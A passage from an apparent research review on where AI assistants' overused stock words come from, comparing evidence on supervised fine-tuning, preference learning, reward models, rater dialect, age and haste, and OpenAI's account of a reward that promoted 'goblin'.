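These counts can support either side. About 70% of the stories with a core word were SFT examples, but such stories made up a larger share of the data in the later stages. The DPO figure is also incomplete, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, while DPO trains on the difference between the two answers. If the rejected stories featured Elias and his lighthouse just as often, the pairs would not directly train the model to write about him more.

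The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with plain imitation. A model that reproduced its SFT examples in proportion would use a core word in about 3% of its stories, but the four models did so in 88.3%. Even compared with the 3.9% share in all the later training data, the odds are nearly 190 times higher. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, since the training stories included a lot of fan fiction about existing characters, whereas the experiment left everything to the model. Hamilton and Mimno do not report how often Elias appears in training answers to equally open requests, which would be a better test of imitation. They did sort the training stories into ten topics, and the lighthouse stories were most concentrated in generic fiction but did not dominate any topic. Misclassification explains little of the gap. On a test set, about a quarter of what the classifier called fiction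 was something else, and correcting for that would raise the overall share from 3.9% to about 5%.

Hamilton and Mimno suspect that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the harmless lighthouse stories as the safest ones to imitate. If removing stories in other styles explained the whole effect, the model would have to drop more than 99% of them. That seems unlikely, since the core words appeared in only 3.9% of the stories to begin with, and many of the others must have been harmless too.

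*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* overstates the lighthouse study by describing it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno found documents that could have taught the pattern, but they did not retrain a model without them. They also conclude that the words' frequency in the data cannot explain their dominance.

An experiment in the study of character names also makes it less likely that models simply copy a list of names from their fine-tuning examples. Google's Gemma 3 27B initially gave the name "Tiber" to 68 characters in about 200 stories. When the prompt banned 20 overused names, "Hemlock" became the most common, with 44 characters. The fine-tuning examples may well determine a model's first choice of name, but something else seems to make it reuse a few names whichever ones are available.

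### Comparing people, base models and instruct models

Studies of scientific prose include far more of the usual stock words, but they separate the training stages less well. Juzek and colleagues compared human text with the output of base and instruct models from six open families: Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5. Each model continued the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, and the original second halves served as the human text.

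To keep one repetitive document from distorting the results, Juzek and colleagues took a window of 50 words and punctuation marks from each text, at the same relative position in all versions, and recorded whether a given word appeared in it at all. If c of R windows contain the word, its smoothed share is

ℓ = (c + ½) / (R + 1)

The *Lexical Alignment Score* (LAS) of a word is the model's share minus the human share:

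LAS = ℓ_model − ℓ_human

A positive score means that the model overuses the word. The second measure, the *Triangulated Preference Shift* (TPS), is meant to capture the part of the overuse that was not already present in the base model:

TPS = min(ℓ_instruct − ℓ_human, ℓ_instruct − ℓ_base) − max(0, ℓ_base − ℓ_human)

Suppose a word appears in 10% of the human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's. The instruct model's share is 0.10 above the human share and 0.08 above the base model's, and the smaller of these gaps is 0.08. The base model's share is 0.02 above the human share, so the TPS is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

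The actual rise from base to instruct in this example is 0.08. The score is lower because the formula subtracts the base model's excess twice, once in comparing instruct with base and again in the last term. For any word that the base model overuses, the formula simplifies to

TPS = (ℓ_instruct − ℓ_human) − 2 × (ℓ_base − ℓ_human)

If the base share were 18% instead of 12%, the score would be −0.06, even though the instruct model would still use the word more than the base model. TPS is therefore a cautious way to find words that became common after pretraining, but it does not measure how much their use rose.

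Across all words, the instruct models were closer to human usage than their base models in five of the six families. For content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), this pattern reversed in four families and weakened in the rest. Later training seems to correct some peculiarities of the base models while introducing others among content words, where stock words are found.

The scores for individual words show the same division. "Furthermore" had an average LAS of 0.077 in the instruct models and a TPS of 0.075, so nearly all of its overuse appeared after the base stage. The same is true of "crucial", which had an LAS of 0.053 and a TPS of 0.052. "Suggest" had a higher LAS, 0.093, but the base models already overused it by 0.096, and it does not appear at the top of the TPS list.

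The base models' excess may partly come from how they generated text. Juzek and colleagues had every model choose the most probable token each time, which makes the results reproducible but exaggerates whatever is already likely. If "suggest" has a 40% chance at some point and every alternative has less, the model will write it every time. A small change in probability can also completely change the output, so the scores do not directly measure how often a chat user would see a word.

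These scores are biased toward common words, as are the gaps between observed and expected shares in published abstracts. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using ratios instead.

The name of the second score, TPS, is misleading here because an instruct model has been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference learning, and TPS compares it only with the base model and with people. A word that the model copied entirely from its SFT examples would get the same score as one that raters had promoted. The Llama comparison by Juzek and Ward has the same limitation. In their conclusion, Juzek and colleagues more accurately attribute the shift to the "instruction/preference stage". They also propose checking their results against OLMo's public training data. One of their six model families, OLMo 2, has public checkpoints after SFT and after DPO, so the same scores could be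 computed for each stage.

### Counting a word at each stage

*The One-Word Census* (2026) contains a count of this kind, though for a word chosen in isolation. The researchers asked successive checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B to "Pick a word" about 200 times each. The base model never answered "serendipity", which the commercial assistants in the study often gave. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. It fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

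The SFT account predicts this pattern, and here preference learning even weakened the habit. However, the word was uncommon in the examples, appearing in 395 of 2.15 million, or about one in 5,400. Perhaps a few of these examples answered very similar requests. SFT may also have taught the model to answer like an assistant in general, including by using words an assistant would choose. Newer base models were trained on a good deal of assistants' writing from the web, so they could have learned to associate those words with assistants before SFT.

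The result did not carry over to smaller models. Neither Olmo 3 7B nor Tülu 3 8B, another open model, gave "serendipity" in 50 attempts at any stage. If the true rate after SFT had been 14%, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand. On the wider set of 96 prompts, though, SFT accounted for most of the movement toward commercial assistants' shared answers in every set of models with intermediate checkpoints. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little after that.

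*Not X, but When* (2026) examines the Mandarin equivalent of the construction "not X but Y". It appeared between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters in the output of commercial assistants, compared with 0.94 times in human writing. Of 12 open checkpoints, including base, SFT and DPO versions, ten had rates below 0.5. So neither SFT nor DPO automatically produces this habit. The open models had different training data from the commercial ones, and some of that data concentrated on mathematics or English, so the result does not show which stage is responsible in the commercial assistants.

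Choosing a single word also differs from ordinary writing, where "delve" has to fit a sentence. A brief search found no counts of how often models use the familiar stock words in ordinary prose after each training stage, though some may exist.

### Where the variety goes

Much more work has measured how varied a model's answers are after each stage of training. This work is relevant because the same training could make a model repeat both ideas and words, although a model could also repeat one without the other.

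Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics and story writing. They converted each answer to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between embeddings, which they call semantic diversity. The figures below are percentage changes from the base model's diversity.

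| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Nearly all of the Think branch's loss of diversity came at SFT. The Instruct branch's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That model had only 38% of the original diversity left, and Instruct SFT raised this to 62%, so the steepest loss within the Instruct branch's own training came at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The Think examples came from two models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources and seem to have restored some of the variety.

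This undermines any claim that one stage is always the cause, and it shows why the label "preference learning" can mislead. Both branches used DPO pairs made by *delta learning*, which sets a stronger model's answer against a weaker model's. The Instruct branch also used pairs judged by a GPT model. If the stronger model uses more stock words than the weaker one, DPO on the delta learning pairs will teach those words even though no rater or reward model preferred them. Much of what DPO transfers in these models may be another assistant's style, which is close to what the SFT account proposes.

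SFT can reduce variety without preference learning. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, fine-tuned models on example answers and had them write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story by attributes that included the main character's name and the location. The more examples a model had trained on, and the more closely it fitted them, the less varied its stories were. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished models, since the researchers changed the amount of training themselves. It shows that imitation can narrow a model's choice of names, though not that it leads models to favour Elias.

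Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety in OLMo 2 differently. They fed ten answers to the same prompt into a separate base model and recorded how surprising the last one was after the other nine. If the answers are alike, the last one is easy to predict. To keep random text from scoring well, they multiplied the surprise by a measure of how plausible each answer was on its own.

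| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Prompts chosen to allow varied answers | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

On general requests, about three quarters of the total fall happened at the SFT stage, compared with a little under two thirds on the other prompts. DPO caused most of the rest. The SFT share may be somewhat too high, because the base model received each prompt as plain text while the later models received it in their chat format, and this change could account for part of the first drop.

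None of these figures measures how often a model uses "crucial". The word could appear in all of ten quite different answers, or in none of ten nearly identical ones. On story prompts, semantic diversity in Olmo 3's Think branch fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues summarise the collapse as "semantic, not lexical". The word-sequence measure doesn't count stock words either, since a model that alternates among "pivotal", "crucial" and "intricate" will score as more varied than one that always writes "important".

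### Predictable writers, and what they reward

If SFT supplies the words by imitation, one might expect a model's writing to become conventional at that stage and change little afterwards. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, through their training. Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, which gave 1,389 usable stories. The researchers used two measures of how predictable the stories were.

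The first measure was each story's average surprise per token, −log p, computed with the other family's base model. A lower average means a more predictable story. Compared with stories by each family's own base model, OLMo 2's stories were 9.2% less surprising after SFT, 7.0% less after DPO and 7.7% less after the final stage. Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising after SFT and 24.0% less after DPO, its last stage. By this measure, the stories became more predictable at SFT and stayed about as predictable afterward.

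The second measure used models from the same family as the model that wrote the story. Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted each story's average surprise under the base model from its average surprise under the fully trained model. A negative result means that training made the story more probable.

| Trained surprise minus base surprise | Base stories | SFT stories | DPO stories | Final stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
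| OLMo 2 | +0.434 | −0.121 | −0.567 | −0.581 |
| Zephyr | +0.243 | −0.139 | −0.325 | same as DPO |

By this measure, the change continued well past SFT. The two ends of the table are weak evidence of this, though, because a model on average assigns its own text a higher log-probability than any other model does. The average difference is the KL divergence between them, which cannot be negative. Base stories must therefore score positive on average and final stories negative, apart from small sampling effects. Nik Khah and Bahreini warn about this problem and put more weight on the middle stages, where neither scoring model wrote the stories. But OLMo 2's DPO model is so close to the final one that its stories get almost the same advantage as the final model's own.

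DPO changed the writing considerably in both families but did not make it easier for an outside model to predict. A preference for particular unusual words would have roughly this effect, since a model that had acquired the preference would assign those words a higher probability than a model trained on ordinary text. Changes in plot, tone or sentence structure could have the same effect. Either way, the result is evidence against the strong claim that preference learning merely keeps what SFT put there.

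It also fits poorly with typicality bias, the proposed tendency of raters to prefer text that is probable under a base model. If DPO had mainly strengthened that preference, surprisal under the outside model should have fallen further from SFT to DPO. Instead it rose very slightly in both families. The rises are too small to mean much, but the expected fall did not appear.

The study also tested models as judges. Language models now supply many preference labels, so a trained model that favors predictable writing could pass on that preference through its labels as well as its example answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each checkpoint 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family and recorded the probability that it would pick each story, averaged over both display orders. They then estimated how the choice depended on predictability, holding length fixed.

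Training made the judges hardly any more likely to choose the more predictable story when asked which was better. The estimated shift was below one percentage point for every trained model, and the upper bound was about five points even for pairs that differed unusually widely in predictability. That bound leaves room for a modest effect, which training could amplify, but these results provide no evidence for a feedback loop in which judges increasingly reward predictable text.

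Asking which story was "more creative" worked much less well. All the trained judges failed a simple check that asked them to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. When asked about creativity, the trained judges also tended to favour longer stories more than their base models did. Training on labels from such judges could therefore reward the wrong things. The study did not test whether stock vocabulary is among them, and a judge with no general preference for predictable text might still favour a story containing "tapestry".

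### Altering one stage at a time

To settle how much SFT contributes, researchers would need word counts and then new training runs. They could start with a fixed list of stock words and a matched list of equally rare words that assistants do not overuse. For each training stage, they would count the words from both lists in the training data, keeping chosen and rejected answers separate, and in the resulting model's output. The same ordinary prompts would be used at every stage. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its data and checkpoints are public.

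Word counts alone would leave the problem found in the lighthouse study, where the data contained the pattern but not often enough to explain the output. The next step is to retrain the model with one stage's data altered and everything else kept the same. In the SFT examples, plain alternatives could replace the stock words, such as "important" for "crucial". The preference pairs could be edited so that each stock word is equally common in the chosen and rejected answers, and the choices no longer favour it.

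The predictions differ sharply. In this invented example, the base model uses a word 4 times per million words and the finished model uses it 120 times. In the last column, SFT multiplies the frequency by 6 and preference learning then multiplies it by 5.

| Training data | If SFT supplies the word | If preference learning supplies it | If each stage multiplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 120 | 120 | 120 |
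| SFT examples altered | 4 | 120 | 20 |
| Preference pairs altered | 120 | 4 | 24 |
| Both altered | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A million words of output from each model would be enough to distinguish a frequency of 4 from one of 120. The comparison should also include a model fine-tuned on answers that people wrote before ChatGPT appeared, because swapping single words leaves the rest of an assistant's style in place. That style might be enough to bring the words back if the base model has already learned from the web that the two go together. The frequency would then stay well above 4 even with both sets of data altered, and researchers would have to look again at pretraining for the cause.

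## Whose preferences the words reflect

Two experiments on human taste seem to conflict. Juzek and Ward reported that people chose the text with more stock words 52.4% of the time, while Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people usually rejected jargon and vagueness, which reward models tolerated or favoured. The results may differ because the two studies asked different people. The studies also differed in what people read and how carefully they had to read it.

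### Two groups of readers

Of the 400 people Juzek and Ward recruited in 2025, 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. The people who judged jargon for Bharadwaj and colleagues lived in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nobody showed both groups the same texts, so these studies can't establish whether African readers enjoy ornate English more than American and British readers do. Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves, and they do not represent any wider population.

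The texts also used different kinds of words. Jargon can shut out readers who lack specialist knowledge, but "crucial" and "underscore" don't, so a reader could dislike jargon and mildly like those words. The amounts differed too. Juzek and Ward picked abstracts rich in such words from Llama's ordinary output, whereas GPT-4o had instructions to exaggerate the jargon. Someone who likes one "intricate" in a paragraph may not like five. Genre could also matter, because readers expect formal words in a scientific abstract, whereas many of the jargon questions came from a website where people chat with assistants.

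Juzek and Ward's participants only had to click, whereas the American and British judges had to justify each choice in writing. Juzek and Ward estimated the minimum reading time at 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character, and discarded ratings made in less than 40% of that time. At seven characters per word, including the space, a pair of 105-word abstracts would take about 37 seconds, so a choice made after 15 seconds still counted. Such quick choices are probably realistic for paid rating work, but people who choose quickly may favour words they would not defend if asked for a reason.

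Both groups also had time to learn what AI prose looks like. That could explain a dislike of assistant-like writing among American and British readers, and may also explain why Juzek and Ward's participants were unenthusiastic about "delve" and "nuanced".

The two results are therefore compatible. To find out whether the two populations differ, researchers would have to give each population both sets of texts, with the same instructions.

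### The dialect hypothesis

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that someone had sent him a proposal containing the word "delve", which he took as a sign of ChatGPT. Many of the people who objected were Nigerians, for whom the word was ordinary. Alex Hern, a journalist at *The Guardian*, then proposed that ChatGPT's use of the word was connected to theirs, because "delve" is common in the business English of African countries where AI companies hired raters. In his summary of Hern's column, the software developer Willison (2024) explains that companies such as OpenAI outsource rating to countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. According to the argument, if these raters prefer answers in their own formal English, training will teach the model to prefer it too.

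The replies to Graham are more about a formal style of English than about particular words. In the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, Stephanie Busari of CNN says that people who learn English as a second language tend to speak it more formally. Oluyomi Ojo, who founded a printing company, says that Americans, unlike Nigerians, write as they speak. Wale Lawal, a magazine editor, considers the love of big words less interesting than the words Nigerians have invented or given new meanings, such as "razz" and "jazz".

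In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Olang traces his style to the composition paper in Kenya's primary-school leaving exam. A wide vocabulary earned marks, so pupils filled exercise books with "wow words". He thinks ChatGPT sounds similar because it learned from books, legal documents and academic papers written in the same sort of formal English that colonial schools taught. He does not mention raters, and they also play no part in a version of the hypothesis described in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), in which models pick up regional words from the web.

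Both explanations would place the source in pretraining, so they don't easily account for the finding that many stock words become common only afterward. But Olang's account of his schooling suggests how raters could matter even if "delve" were rare in Kenyan English. A person who learned that impressive vocabulary earns marks may reward it in other people's writing, including words they seldom use themselves.

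### What is known about where raters worked

Companies did hire people in these countries to work on AI. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, paid less than two dollars an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a year-long investigation of online piecework that included interviews with workers in Nigeria and elsewhere in Africa. Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, had workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan until it cut off their access in March 2024.

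None of this proves that Nigerians or Kenyans chose between the answers that shaped a particular assistant's style. The Kenyan work that *Time* described was labelling harmful text, not picking the better of two answers. Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey reported in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at about 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. The survey is too small to rule out Nigerian influence on later models, but it doesn't support the idea that Nigerians dominated the work. Juzek and Ward note that public information about raters is limited.

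### What the corpora show

In the 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward searched for their 21 focal words in the International Corpus of English, a set of collections of English from different countries, most about a million words long. They found no sign that the words are especially common in any one variety of English, and concluded that this initial analysis does not support the dialect hypothesis.

The collections suit this comparison because they follow a common plan, so each contains similar kinds of text. But they are too small to count rare words reliably. If one variety used "delve" once per million words, its collection would contain the word about once. If another variety used it four times as often, its collection would still contain it at most once about 9% of the time. The check could therefore reveal a large difference in usage but might easily miss a fourfold one. Much larger collections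 of web text sorted by country, some of which predate ChatGPT, could give firmer counts.

Usage is also an indirect measure of preference. The hypothesis requires raters to choose answers containing the words, and people can prefer writing unlike their own. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) gives a similar reason for caution. It compared the features of several varieties of English in messages to ChatGPT with those in the replies. For Nigerian English, the count of missing articles, as in "do traditional wedding", fell from 11.5 in the messages to 0.5 in the replies. Only 4% of borrowed words reappeared, compared with 92% for one common feature of standard American English.

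ChatGPT evidently did not learn to write Nigerian English as a whole, but that does not refute the narrower claim about "delve". Preference learning can promote only what the model already writes at least occasionally, so a rater who would have liked "razz" could not choose it if no answer contained it. Also, a Nigerian rater choosing an answer for formal use might well reject missing articles and approve of "delve".

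### A test with two generations of Llama

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for the influence of Nigerian raters more directly. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before Remotasks left Nigeria, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, four months after it left. If Nigerians rated answers for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should have moved toward Nigerian English in its later training. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI's raters, citing Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company. Neither company has published a list of which raters worked on which models.

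Chooi had base and instruct versions of both models answer the same prompts, and counted the *bigrams*, or pairs of adjacent words, in their answers. He compared the counts with those from 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and about seven million words of American English. He measured the differences using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no bigrams in common.

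| Distance | Llama 2, base → instruct | Llama 3.1, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| From the Nigerian texts | 0.6913 → 0.6946 | 0.6915 → 0.7091 |
| From the American texts | 0.7062 → 0.7128 | 0.7064 → 0.7224 |
| American minus Nigerian | 0.0149 → 0.0182 | 0.0149 → 0.0133 |

The last row shows the main result. The two base models were equally close to Nigerian English relative to American English. Later training raised the difference by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1, as the hypothesis predicts. But Llama 2 moved closer to Nigerian English only in relative terms, because its distance from the Nigerian texts rose slightly while its distance from the American texts rose more.

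The bigrams behind the result differ in formality. "It is" and "is not" made Llama 2's output more similar to the Nigerian texts, while "it's a" and "it's not" made Llama 3.1's more similar to the American ones. Chooi connects this to the prestige of formal English in Nigeria. He also argues that if later training simply made models more formal, Llama 3.1 would have dropped contractions too. That argument depends on the two models being trained similarly apart from the raters, and Chooi acknowledges that their fine-tuning examples may have differed. Meta could also have wanted a less formal assistant by 2024.

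The American texts may also be less formal for reasons unrelated to nationality. Other American bigrams include "i was", "and then" and "trying to", which look like storytelling. Chooi says a difference in the kinds of text could explain the result, and he found no better-matched collections.

For "delve" itself, the counts are too small to decide much.

| Texts | Bigrams containing "delve" | Per million |
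|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12.5 |
| American English | 22 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2, instruct | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, instruct | 12 | 49 |

The Nigerian rate is about four times the American one, which fits what the Nigerians who answered Graham said. After the base stage, the rate rose eightfold in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1, but one more "delve" from the Llama 2 base model would have reversed that order. The number of actual uses may be even smaller, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two bigrams. The model that Chooi believes had no Nigerian raters ended up using "delve" more, though he draws no conclusion about the word.

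The hypothesis was also mainly about "delve". It explains "underscore" and "showcasing" less well, and the overused words have changed faster than a dialect does. Juzek and Ward suggest that the shift from "delves" in ChatGPT-3.5 to "underscore" in GPT-4o-mini may have happened because OpenAI intervened or because raters had begun to react against the overused words, though differences in method could also be responsible. A change in where raters lived could have contributed, but nobody has shown that "underscore" is characteristic of another country's English.

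### Raters in a hurry

Raters' nationality may matter less than their working conditions. Juzek and Ward point out that raters are often underpaid and short of time, which would encourage them to skim and to judge an answer by its vocabulary. Readers often take fluent, sophisticated prose as a sign of good content, a shortcut that was more useful before language models.

Other research also shows that style can influence judgements that are supposed to concern content. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive and complex answers were, and found that people noticed fewer factual errors when the writing was assertive. Neither study tested single words, and a sentence can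 be assertive without any stock vocabulary.

This explanation applies to raters anywhere. It also fits the difference between the two experiments, since the people who had to justify their choices were the ones who rejected jargon. But it does not explain why training favoured "delve" over other formal verbs. That could be because raters learned at school to associate certain words with good marks, or because the starting model already used some formal words more than others. Juzek and Ward also suspect that raters saw few scientific abstracts. If so, the preference must have formed on other kinds of writing, and the model then generalised it to scientific prose.

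### Younger raters and words already on the rise

Juzek and Ward suggest that the raters' age may also matter. Rating work attracts young people, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The model could have picked up a change in English from young raters, whose generation was leading it, and then accelerated that change.

The linguist Mark Liberman documents part of that rise in a July 2024 Language Log post, *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* In PubMed, "delve" had been gaining on "explore" since 2009, even though "explore" was also becoming more common. In a historical collection of American English, "delve" had been rising since the 1940s. Such drift is normal; "explore", for example, was 1.76 times as frequent as "investigate" in the 1820s, 0.38 times in the 1940s and 1.43 times in the 2000s.

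As Liberman says, none of this accounts for the rise between 2022 and 2024, when the share of PubMed entries containing a form of "delve" went from 35 to 591 per 100,000, a factor of nearly 17. Like the other explanations, the age explanation works only if training amplified the trend. It also requires evidence that younger people liked the words more, since a word can become more common for eighty years with every generation using it more. Many words that were rising before 2022 never became stock vocabulary. Liberman asks why ChatGPT should promote "delve" and not "probe", "seek" or "sift", and wonders whether the reason is who was hired to rate responses.

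### Separating dialect, age and task

Chooi proposes training copies of the same supervised fine-tuned model, each on the choices of raters from a different English-speaking population. That would show whether the choice of population changes a model's style, but not why, because raters in Lagos and London could also differ in age, schooling, pay and the time they spend on each answer.

A rating experiment could separate these causes at a lower cost. Researchers would recruit younger and older people in countries such as Nigeria, India and the United States, and show everyone the same pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair would differ by only one word. Half of each group would have 15 seconds to choose. The other half would have unlimited time but would have to give a reason. Some pairs would test other formal words, including ones that are common in Nigerian English but rare in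 assistants' output, and ones that were spreading before 2022 but did not become stock words.

| Explanation | Who should like the stock words most | What else they should like | Effect of careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | People from countries where the words are common | Other formal words common there | Little |
| Age | Younger people in every country | Other words that were spreading | Little |
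| Task | Anyone in a hurry | Formal words in general | The preference shrinks |

More than one of these patterns could appear. The main difficulty is the number of ratings needed. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups requires about 1,570 independent ratings per group, and a difference of 2.4 points requires about 6,800. The study would need still more if the same person gave several ratings, or if it also tested whether the effect of haste differs between countries. Participants should also say afterwards which words they associate with AI, because a Nigerian who has been accused of using ChatGPT to write emails may now avoid "delve" for that reason alone.

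An easier first step would be to reanalyze existing ratings. Juzek and Ward recorded how quickly participants responded, and the participants' ages had a standard deviation of nearly ten years. If haste or youth makes raters favor the stock words, faster or younger participants should have chosen the abstracts with more of those words more often. With 213 participants left after exclusions, only a fairly large difference would be detectable.

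### Whether overuse is a failure of alignment

In AI research, *alignment* usually means making a system do what people want. Juzek and Ward call a model misaligned for a particular group if its output does not match that group's opinions, values or expectations. By this definition, an assistant that says "delve" could be aligned with its raters but misaligned with its users. Juzek and Ward call the overuse of such words "a sort of misalignment" but leave open whether developers should correct it, since the answer depends on whose taste a model ought to follow.

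There is a good case that the method worked if raters like these words and the model learned that preference. Most published complaints come from the Global North, and Juzek and Ward observe that linguistic influence has usually flowed from North to South. Treating American or British taste as correct and a Kenyan rater's taste as an error would need a justification. Developers can justify favoring users' taste without claiming that anyone's English is better, because they hire raters to stand in for users. If the two groups want different things, the developer has chosen a poor sample, however accurately the model learned from it.

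The defence also wrongly assumes that a choice between two answers shows how often a rater wants to see a word. A rater who slightly prefers an answer containing "crucial" has not asked for the word in half of all answers. Users object mainly to the repetition, which becomes obvious only after reading many answers, but raters compare just two at a time. Because training can turn a slight preference into a large change in frequency, a model could learn each comparison correctly and still write in a way its raters would find tiresome. The skimming explanation weakens the defence further. If raters favoured a word only because they had no time to read, the model's use of it reflects their working conditions rather than anything they value.

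The overuse also does not clearly benefit the people whose English it may resemble. A therapist quoted by BusinessDay used a word her correspondent did not know, and the correspondent told her that she would have seemed to be using ChatGPT if they had not known each other. Another Nigerian simplified the writing in her thesis to stop a detector from flagging it. Chooi warns that such detectors may wrongly flag the writing of people in the countries where raters live more often than that of people elsewhere. This can happen whether or not Nigerian raters taught any model to write "delve", because detectors and suspicious readers respond only to the resemblance.

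Juzek and Ward suggest that developers could hire a more varied group of raters or rebalance the preference data after collecting it. Hiring more widely would help if raters favor these words because of their dialect or age. If haste is the cause, other raters would make the same choices when equally rushed, and developers would have to give them more time.

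## What happens when the reward is added or removed

Researchers have deliberately added a preference to a reward model and used it to train language models, and OpenAI has described finding and removing a reward that favoured answers mentioning goblins. Such interventions are better evidence of cause than correlations in preference data, because a word can appear in high-scoring answers without causing the high scores. Hiring other raters, or giving raters more time, would change the preference data and so would also test whether raters are the source of the stock vocabulary, but a brief search found no trial of this kind.

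### Adding a preference for bold type and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took 71,600 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, the public dataset rated by GPT-4, and deleted those that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one used bold type, or a list. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs per format, made in the same way as the added ones.

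| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

These shares are about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs. A hundred examples were enough to make the reward model favour lists, and 500 raised bold type from a slight advantage to an 88% win rate. With only 200 test pairs, the increase from 57.5% to 61% could be chance, but the larger increases are very unlikely to be chance. The rest of the data stayed the same, so the added pairs are the obvious cause.

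This experiment tested formatting rather than vocabulary, and its design made the preference unusually easy to learn. Deleting the pairs that contained the format had removed every counterexample, so the reward model's only evidence about the format came from the added pairs, which all favored it. A word like "crucial" would appear in thousands of ordinary pairs, often in the rejected answer. Suppose a word appears in just one of the two answers in 7,000 pairs, and that answer wins half the time. Adding 500 pairs in which the answer with the word always wins would raise its win rate to only 53.3%. A reward model with no other evidence would then score an answer about 0.13 points higher for containing the word. That preference is far weaker than the 88% preference for the format, but with β at 0.1 it would still multiply the word's odds by 3.8 at the optimum of training.

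Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then used a reward model with both preferences to train a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B that had hardly ever used bold type.

| Training | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Bold type became over 70 times as common after three rounds of DPO. All the DPO runs used the same number of prompts, but in the one-round run the reward model compared only answers from the starting model, while each round of the three-round run used fresh answers from the latest model. That model also became the new reference model, so the KL penalty limited only how far the model moved within a round. At the exact optimum, three rounds with the same reward would cube the factor exp(δ/β), so repeating preference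 learning in this way could turn a small bonus for a word into a large one.

The added pairs probably did not cause all of this growth. Zhang and colleagues also list two models that other groups had trained from the same starting point, using reward models without the added pairs. One used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, and the other used lists in 57.4%. Those groups used more preference data, so the comparison is not exact, but ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as the deliberately added pairs.

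A separate set of runs, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, had a better control. DPO increased both formats even when the reward model was trained without the added pairs. Bold type increased further when the reward model was trained on extra pairs favouring it. The extra preference for bold type therefore passed from the reward model into the answers, adding to an increase that occurred without it.

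### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

The closest case involving vocabulary was accidental. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of comparing things to goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

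A very small reward can produce a 175% rise. If the word was rare, its odds rose by a factor of about 2.75, which requires a reward gap of 0.10 points when β is 0.1. Raters would create that gap by choosing the answer with the word 52.5% of the time. OpenAI has published neither its β nor how often the word appeared before the rise, so this calculation gives only a sense of scale.

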